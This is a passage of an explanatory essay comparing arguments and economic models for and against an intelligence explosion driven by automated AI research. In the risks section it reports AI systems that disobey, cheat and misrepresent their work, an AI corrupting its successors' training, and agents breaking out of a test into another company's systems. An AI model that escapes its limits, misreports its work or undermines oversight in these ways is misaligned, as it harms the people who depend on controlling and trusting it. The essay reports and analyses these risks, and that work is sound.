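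Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum generation time would prevent intelligence from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the rise could still be very fast. Suppose Chalmers's generations start at two years and halve in length until they reach a floor of one month. If intelligence grows by 10 per cent per generation, it rises a hundredfold in about seven and a half years, compared with just under four years without the floor and 98 years if every generation takes two years. Ord also shows that even with a constant generation time, intelligence can grow faster than any exponential if the gains themselves keep growing.

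### The defeaters

Even if machines could go on designing better machines, they or their owners might not do so. Chalmers divides the possible causes into unfavourable situations and a lack of motivation:

- Disasters, such as a world war or a technological accident, could stop progress. AI systems might cause the disaster themselves.
- Resources such as energy or money could run short. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature end this way, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.
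- People might not want to build such machines. The machines might not want successors either, as Good had noticed, and people might even design them not to.
- Governments, or other AI+ systems, might actively prevent further development.

Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely of these. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not attempt it, since a foreign power might then create advanced AI first. He also points out that a single AI+ that wanted to create better AI would be enough to continue the process if it came first, though other AI+ systems might be able to stop it if it came later.

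The phrase "absent defeaters" makes the argument easier to defend but, in one respect, less informative. Chalmers admits that the line between a defeater and a missing capacity is blurred, and that resource limits could count as either. If a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, it could prevent an explosion for a century without making any of the three premises false. Anyone who wants to predict whether an explosion will happen therefore still has to examine the chip supply.

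### Bostrom's rate equation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put speed directly into the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the form in which Thorstad gives it, his equation is:

Rate of intelligence change = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. If a system's design effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. To get an explosion, Bostrom also supposed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling a system's intelligence halves the effort needed to gain the next unit.

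On this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. The figures follow if outside designers keep working at their original rate while the system adds effort of its own:

dI/dt = k·I·(1 + I)

I is the system's intelligence, which starts at 1. Inside the brackets, the 1 is the outside designers' effort and the I is the system's own effort. The I in front of the brackets comes from falling recalcitrance, and the constant k is set so that the outside designers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months.

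Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall because of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. The eighteenfold rise alone does not show this, because recalcitrance is effort per unit of capacity, not per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added roughly three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per transistor was far lower. If transistors counted as intelligence, Thorstad's correction would lower the exponent p in the earlier growth equation only from 2 to about 1.8, and any value above 1 gives an explosion.

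His other criticism is stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of transistors instead brought the same small step in intelligence, that step came to require eighteen times the effort, so recalcitrance did rise. Bostrom and Thorstad can therefore read opposite trends in the same history of chips, depending on how they convert hardware into intelligence.

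### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the size of the project

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the problem as one of returns on investment, asking whether an AI that invests its intelligence in improving itself gets enough back to reinvest on the same scale. He makes his earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction more exact by using the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron led to in the next generation. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

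Fermi's reactor had a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance because he understood the atoms. Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands intelligence nearly so well, so people who keep adding to an AI system might cross a threshold without predicting it.

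He describes three broad possibilities:

- With k below 1, returns fall off steeply. Suppose that work w buys an improvement of only log(w). An investment of 1,000 units returns about 6.91 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting that raises the return to only 6.915. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would then achieve little more than one.
- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react.
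- With k well above 1 and quick reinvestment, a single system improves its own software, or buys or steals more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a new factory.

Yudkowsky favours the last, citing human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative. It should have taken far longer if each advance in intelligence were exponentially harder than the one before. He also argues that AI could do more than human history suggests. People have used the gains from farming, science and computing to improve almost everything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge or speed up, whereas an AI could do both to its own mind.

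Yudkowsky calls this summary of evolution "incredibly oversimplified". It is still evidence against the view that intelligence hits steeply falling returns everywhere, since natural selection does not seem to have encountered them on the way to human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, or about engineers, who may find different things easy. The selection effect that troubled Chalmers also applies here, because only a lineage that kept advancing would have produced anyone to study it. The argument about reinvestment is better, but it shows only that AI has an extra feedback loop, not how strong that loop is.

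The American economist Robin Hanson disagreed about where progress comes from. Yudkowsky attributes the middle possibility roughly to him, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, progress is the sum of many small contributions from several billion people, and no single project supplies more than a tiny fraction of it. If a project that does 1 per cent of the world's AI research suddenly became ten times as productive, total progress would rise by only 9 per cent. For some time the project would still gain more from other people's discoveries than from its own.

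Hanson also expected rapid growth. He had forecast that machine intelligence would cut the doubling time of the world economy to between a month and a year, and an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about who would own the growth and how much warning others would get than about whether the growth would happen. A project can get far ahead of everyone else if it keeps its discoveries secret and can make most of what it needs. AI developers can keep an algorithm secret, at least for a while, but they buy their chips and electricity from a very large economy. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for an intelligence explosion driven by software, and Hanson's objection is stronger once progress depends on more hardware.

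In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, Hanson also objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that scores have risen by about three points a decade. Three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, enough for AI+ at best.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the claims about growth. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that growth will be exponential or faster and will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them. An intelligence explosion that compressed ten years of progress into one and then stopped would not meet this definition, so it could happen even if all his arguments are correct.

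Thorstad first argues that the growth an intelligence explosion requires is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. One reply is that growth has accelerated before. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. But population growth later slowed, as Thorstad stresses, so history suggests that acceleration can last a long time but will probably end. The objection is a good reason to demand evidence for an explosion, but it does not count against one once there is some.

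Physical limits are the hardest to dispute. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. Chalmers agreed that physics rules out infinite growth, but thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limit. Ord similarly replies that a growth curve that goes to infinity can still describe most of a rise correctly if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. So physical limits mainly restrict how far an explosion can go. They would prevent one only if today's systems were already close to the ceiling, and Thorstad doesn't show that they are.

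Bottlenecks are more serious because they can apply from the beginning. An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part allows, so if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Thorstad says in one place that a remaining bottleneck would slow self-improvement and in another that a single one would "halt an intelligence explosion". A tenfold speedup would still fit a century of progress into a decade, which is what Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects from AI that can replace human researchers. In the earlier two-stage example, where half the work could not be improved, the speed could at most double, and few people would call that an explosion. Bottlenecks can therefore limit an explosion or prevent it, depending on how much of the work they affect and whether AI can find a way round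 them.

Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find also works from the beginning. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. Since the difficulty lies in the pond, better anglers cannot remove it. This is true, but the number of anglers can grow too. Ord sets out a model, adapted from the economist Charles Jones, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers. In this model:

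p = 1 + λ − β

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling makes the next 1.32 times as hard but brings 1.52 times as much effective research, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. With the values swapped, it takes 1.15 times as long, and progress slows. Harder ideas therefore rule out a software intelligence explosion only if β is at least as large as λ, and philosophy cannot settle which is larger. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a similar condition for an explosion, that self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas.

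The remaining objection is that intelligence rises more slowly than the inputs behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. Part of this linear pattern comes from the choice of scale. In chess, a player with a 400-point rating lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, so each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds by the same factor. The choice of scale does not explain the weather forecasting result, however, and Thorstad can reasonably ask for a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially and also predicts the ability to design better AI.

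Defenders can avoid the question by leaving intelligence out of the loop. In the model with λ and β, better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers, none of whom has to be cleverer than the others. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and says that an intelligence explosion still needs its own model. Thorstad's objection does not apply to this loop, but the loop proves less than Chalmers wanted, because a million competent researchers may never have the idea that one much better researcher would. They could still change the world very quickly. Chalmers thought that a being able to do in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, if not as far as we are above mice.

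## The case that automating AI research would set off an explosion

The most developed current argument for an intelligence explosion concerns what Ord calls a labour explosion, rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set it out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI can do everything a remote research employee of an AI company can do, and that the number of chips stops growing at that point, then ask whether progress would still speed up.

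In reality companies would keep buying chips, but the assumption of a fixed stock is a response to critics who expect slow factories to hold AI back. Any progress must then come from software, a word Eth and Davidson use broadly to cover learning algorithms, training data, adjustments made after the main training run, and "scaffolding", the ordinary programs around a model that let it use tools or work with other models.

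Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that switches its training chips to running the finished model can run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated this number at hundreds of thousands for a leading model in early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They estimated that the world had perhaps hundreds of thousands of AI software researchers, most of whom did not work on the most advanced systems.

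The first automated researchers might be slow, however. If a model had to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson reply that they would not stay slow for long, since by their estimate the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months.

### Why the threshold is one

They explain the feedback loop with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many more papers each doubling takes than the last. If each takes three times as many (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months,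 and all later doublings happen within eight months of the start. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of AIs doubles each time.

The return to research, r, measures this as the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. At r = 1, the next doubling of software takes as much research as the entire field has done so far, which is twice what the previous doubling took. Twice as many AIs are now doing the research, so this doubling takes the same time as the last. If work can be divided among more researchers without loss, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the notation of the previous section, r is λ/β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

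Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even the second case gives roughly a thirtyfold improvement in the first year, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to the current yearly gain from software and chips together. Slowing progress could still be uncomfortable, because it would start from systems that can already do all of AI research.

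They rely mostly on Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, for past values of r. Epoch compared how fast efficiency and research effort had grown in several fields. In computer vision, where programs learn to recognise images, it measured effort by counting the people who had published on the subject.

| Field | Central estimate of r | How close it is to current AI research |
|---|---|---|
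| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) | closest, but measures the cost of training, not of running copies |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | measures how much data is needed, not how much computation |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | older programs that did not learn from data |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | usually involves no learning |
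| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic puzzles) | 3.5 | usually involves no learning |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 | Eth and Davidson's own rough division of 28% yearly efficiency growth by 7% growth in programmers |

These figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after training, either of which might double r, so Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold, because past researchers had ever more computing power and the automated researchers in this scenario would not. They estimate a 30 to 60 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion if chips stay fixed and people do not intervene. Their estimate is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it depends more on the adjustments than on the measurements.

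### Experiments, training runs and stubborn tasks

The most serious obstacle Eth and Davidson consider is the compute needed for experiments. An idea for a better algorithm is of little use until someone has tested it, and millions of researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would each have very little compute for testing. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. But this helps only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If they need tests nearly as large as the latest model, the tests will grow along with the models.

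They also expect automated researchers to learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its 2023 language model, from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. This is good evidence that small runs can predict how well a known method will perform at a larger size, but weaker evidence that they can identify which new methods will work at that size, because some methods help only large models. Eth and Davidson's other suggestions, such as removing bugs beforehand and stopping failed experiments early, would save compute whether or not small runs can identify new methods.

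The second obstacle is the length of training runs, which can take months. If every new generation of AI needs a run of the same length, each cycle of the loop takes at least that long. Companies could, however, use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A thirtyfold gain could cut the run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the limit is 20 months.

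Ord's point about minimum generation times also applies to training runs, so their length is more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent it. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the time from full automation to superhuman AI up to three times as long.

The third obstacle, tasks that AI cannot do, does not arise in the model because the model starts when AI can do them all. Before that point, Eth and Davidson argue, people would concentrate on whatever was left. If AI did 95 per cent of the tasks, the remaining 5 per cent would get 20 times as much human effort as before. This would help with tasks that more people can speed up, such as choosing research directions, but not with waiting for a result. The economists' objections start from tasks that extra people cannot speed up. Because the model assumes full automation, a single task that AI cannot do could also delay the explosion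 for a long time without counting against the argument.

### Three years of progress in one

Whether r is above 1 does not settle how dramatic the result would be. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a model to estimate this. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the intellectual labour. Their simulations draw at random from ranges for four inputs:

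- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as these AIs start work. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The return to research, r, starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is how far it can improve before no better algorithm exists for the same chips. The range is 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. As software nears this ceiling, r falls towards zero.
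- The effect of extra researchers is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when their number doubles. The range is 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed stock of compute.

They conclude that the explosion would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They see about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. A year of progress means the combined gains from software and chips in a recent year. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

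The median for r began as Epoch's figure for computer vision and went through five adjustments:

| Step | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Past research on computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after training bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
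| Returns get worse before automation arrives, assumed to be by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment has a reason behind it, but the adjustments are large compared with the final estimate's distance from the threshold. Without the first adjustment, the estimate would be about 0.6. Without the adjustment for larger machines, it would be about 2.1. Someone who disagreed with Davidson and Houlden about one adjustment could therefore conclude that progress would slow down, or that it would accelerate much more sharply.

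The headline result is less sensitive to r than this suggests, because the feedback loop adds little speed at the median values. Each doubling of software at first takes about 97 per cent as long as the last. Acceleration ends after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, when the pace is at most about a third above the initial eightfold jump. Software supplies half of recent overall progress, so a year of software improving eight times as fast, with no further acceleration, would already count as four years of overall progress. The typical outcome in this model therefore comes mostly from the initial jump. The more extreme outcomes, with ten years of progress in one, do depend on a strong feedback loop and distant limits.

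The size of the burst is therefore at least as important as r, and there is little evidence about it. Five AI researchers' survey answers imply that software would improve about 10 times as fast, or 28 times as fast when they judged each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easier discoveries.

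The limits of software are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden started from the computation a human brain does in 30 years of learning, perhaps a ten-thousandth of what it would take to train the first automated researcher. To estimate how much better than the brain a learning system could be, they multiplied guesses about the gains from better data, fewer biological constraints and closer teamwork. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the web forum LessWrong, one of the two agreed it was a fair criticism that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

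The model gives much the same results in two variants, one that adds time for retraining and one in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. All versions assume that nobody pauses to study a new system or check that it is safe. A company that stopped for two months after each of six generations would add a year to the process.

### Christiano's slower takeoff

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, described a more gradual path in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling in four years before it first completes one in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 per cent a year, whereas world output has been growing at around 3 per cent, which doubles it in about 23 years.

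Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is quite good at it. People will use the weaker system profitably, so its effects on the economy will already be large when the stronger one arrives. A slow takeoff in this sense brings upheaval earlier than a fast one, because the years before the most powerful systems arrive are already very unusual. It also gives governments and competitors more warning.

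A software intelligence explosion could fail Christiano's test even if AI improved smoothly. A company might automate its own research first, since it understands that work best, and then make several years of progress before hospitals and factories had adopted the earlier models. The economy would not have had time for a four-year doubling. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly useful AI spreads, which the two Forethought models leave out. The test is also easier to apply in hindsight, because a four-year doubling takes four years to observe.

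### Thousands of researchers become millions

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) gave the case more prominent support in September 2026 with *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson also took part, so the paper does not independently confirm their work, but it shows that senior people at two leading companies take the possibility seriously.

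Chan and colleagues start from recent progress in automation. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and the best can complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. They also say that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work. If the recent trend in task length continues, AI could complete research projects that take experts months by mid-2028.

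One estimate of the size of an automated research workforce is based on how many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, language models can produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of people.

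The calculation assumes that all of that computing power goes to research rather than to customers. It also assumes that an AI with the skill of a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. If the first such AIs needed a thousand times as many tokens, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 20,000, which is still more than the number of people at these companies. The inference from the number of researchers to the amount of progress is more doubtful, because copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

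### How strong the evidence is

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r, the return to research, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, though in two of the three the 90 per cent interval extends below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

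That timing depends on more than r. The calculation uses averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort the paper lists as an obstacle. If r stays the same but λ is 0.3, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, each doubling takes 94 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about six years. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump when the millions of new researchers begin work.

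Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the historical estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger machines. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains only when developers train it with a lot of compute. But most estimates omit improvements made after training, which makes them too low. And if a million mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, a more capable model is worth more than the estimates imply.

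They are similarly cautious about the other obstacles. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where results are quick to check, as in mathematics, coding and much of AI research, but less easily in biology. An explosion might therefore begin in AI research and reach other fields much later.

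The group conclude that a coherent route to an explosion fits the existing evidence, and that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one. The evidence supports this modest conclusion but not a confident forecast.

### Risks and policies

Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of risk. The first is that AI develops faster than society can adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Computer security is different, because attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI.

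The second is a loss of oversight and control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skill to recognise them. An AI with harmful aims could also corrupt the training of its successors. The group's early example of AI acting outside its intended limits is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

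The third is that checks on power would erode. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. An explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, and a government that expected a rival to gain such a lead might attack first.

They admit that all three could be milder. AI might surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it does in general. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow AI's effects on the physical world, and AI could also speed up safety research. If competitors catch up quickly, perhaps no one will keep a decisive lead.

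Their first policy priority is visibility. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI performs, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outside auditors could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. This is the best supported of the proposals, and would be useful even to someone who expects a fizzle, because the missing figures would show whether r is above 1 and whether compute limits progress.

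The second priority is the ability to steer and slow an explosion. Governments could make further development depend on safety measures, prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres, and require that some of it take place on networks cut off from the internet. They could also support safety research, share information about incidents with other countries, and develop methods to verify international agreements. Another option is to cap how much capabilities may grow in a given period, which GovAI's summary of the paper calls a speed limit. Regulators would need an agreed measure of capability to enforce the cap, and none exists. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

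The third priority is preparing for the consequences. The group propose emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control; better medical defences against engineered diseases; and legal limits on governments' own use of AI. They want citizens and civil society to have AI tools good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses. Many of these measures take years to put in place, so governments would have to start before they knew whether an explosion was coming.

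## The economists' case that bottlenecks would limit growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. In that time inventors introduced electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these inventions also made research more productive, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, starts from this record. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it could well make growth accelerate, but only slowly. In lecture slides with the same title, he also raises the gloomier possibility that the great inventions kept growth from slowing, and that AI is the next one needed to keep it at 2 per cent.

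Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stresses that Jones readily accepts rapid progress in AI itself. The argument is about what else has to improve before the whole economy speeds up.

### Ideas get harder to find

New ideas are one such thing, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that they take more and more research effort to produce. They split growth into the effective number of researchers and research productivity, which is how much growth each researcher produces. Across many industries, the number of researchers rose while their productivity fell. Doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, the rise that Thorstad used against Bostrom. Research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8 per cent a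 year, halving roughly every ten years, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). Similarly, crop yields rose fairly steadily for decades, while the research devoted to raising them grew several times over.

The chip record is still consistent with an intelligence explosion. Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, so the rise in researchers was spread over some 21 doublings. Each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before, far below the twofold rise at which the self-improvement loop would stop speeding up.

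The figures for the economy as a whole are much worse. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value from Bloom and colleagues under which each doubling of the stock of ideas means that eight times as much research is needed to maintain the same percentage growth rate. The estimates for AI software in the previous section lie between these two cases. An explosion that starts in software could therefore weaken as it spreads to fields where ideas are harder to find.

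As new ideas get harder to find, later doublings take longer, but this does little to reduce the initial jump in speed when a company adds millions of automated researchers. Overseers would therefore have less time than one might expect, and they would be busiest checking results at the start.

### Weak links

Even if ideas stayed as easy to find as they are now, growth could stall because something else ran short. Economists call the scarce input a weak link. Their standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring became brittle in cold weather. Better engines would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's model of economic development.

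Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which first circulated in 2017. They treat production as a set of tasks, some of which machines gradually take over. As machines make their tasks cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on the tasks that still need human labour. Growth then depends increasingly on the tasks that improve slowly, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. For example, a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But falling prices have offset the growth in the use of information technology, which Jones shows still accounts for only a few per cent of the value the US economy produces.

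How severe the problem is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that AI research uses two equally weighted inputs, compute (K) and research labour (L), and that both start at 1. A standard formula for research output Y is:

Y = (½Kᵉ + ½Lᵉ)^(1/e), where e = (σ − 1)/σ

If compute stays at 1 and labour (L) rises a million-fold, the effect on output depends on σ. With σ = 0.5, e is −1 and output is 1/(½ + ½/L). As L grows, ½/L shrinks towards zero, so output can at most double. With σ = 2, e is ½ and output rises to (½ + ½·1,000)², or about 250,000 times its starting level.

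| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in labour, and a further hundred-thousandfold increase adds very little. As in the cost disease, if each input earns what it adds to output, labour's share of the cost falls from a half to 9 per cent after the first tenfold increase, and compute takes the rest. Rapid early progress may therefore not last at low elasticities. Nobody has measured this elasticity well for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two estimates, one below 1 and one above.

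Benjamin Jones (2025) uses similar reasoning to ask how much AI can accelerate different research fields. In his model, this depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Under the formula above with σ at 0.5, if AI takes over tasks that account for half the cost of research and does them ten times as productively as people, research output rises to 1.8 times its original level. Making the AI infinitely productive at the same tasks raises output only to 2 times the original level. Keeping it ten times as productive but extending it to tasks that account for nine-tenths of the cost raises output to 5.3 times. Beyond a certain point, extending AI to more tasks therefore increases output more than making it better at the tasks it already does.

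If weak links of this kind exist inside AI research, they give overseers time by slowing the growth of capability. But human review might be one of these weak links. If AI did everything in a laboratory except check that a new model was safe, checking would take up a growing share of the time and cost of each new generation of models. A company racing its competitors would then gain a great deal by checking less.

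### What infinite software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link model to the whole economy. They first suppose that AI makes everything now done by software infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output, so with an elasticity of 0.5 total output would rise by only about 2 per cent. They then suppose that AI does the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by a little under a fifth. At 0.5 it rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples.

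These figures are low partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed. People whose cognitive work AI took over would presumably find other work. If all the freed labour and capital moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 78 per cent. Accountants would not become electricians that easily, so the true gain is probably somewhere in between. Both estimates are of a one-off rise in the level of output, spread over the years the change takes, and exclude any effect of AI on research.

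To include that effect, Jones and Tonetti first look at how automation raised growth in the past. In their model, a company replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. In the US private business sector, machines' productivity at their tasks rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

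These estimates depend on knowing which tasks companies had automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti got this information by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this a "heroic measurement". They report that if the true rate of automation was half what the tool found, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The claim that automation drove most past growth therefore depends heavily on how accurately the tool measured past automation.

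### An explosion that takes decades

The second half of the paper simulates the future. Automation produces more ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Whether this loop runs away depends on a number, Φ, which is roughly:

Φ = (g + x/(1 − σ)) / G

Here g is the growth rate of human productivity at given tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 per cent a year. G is the growth rate of total output, 3 per cent, and x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1.

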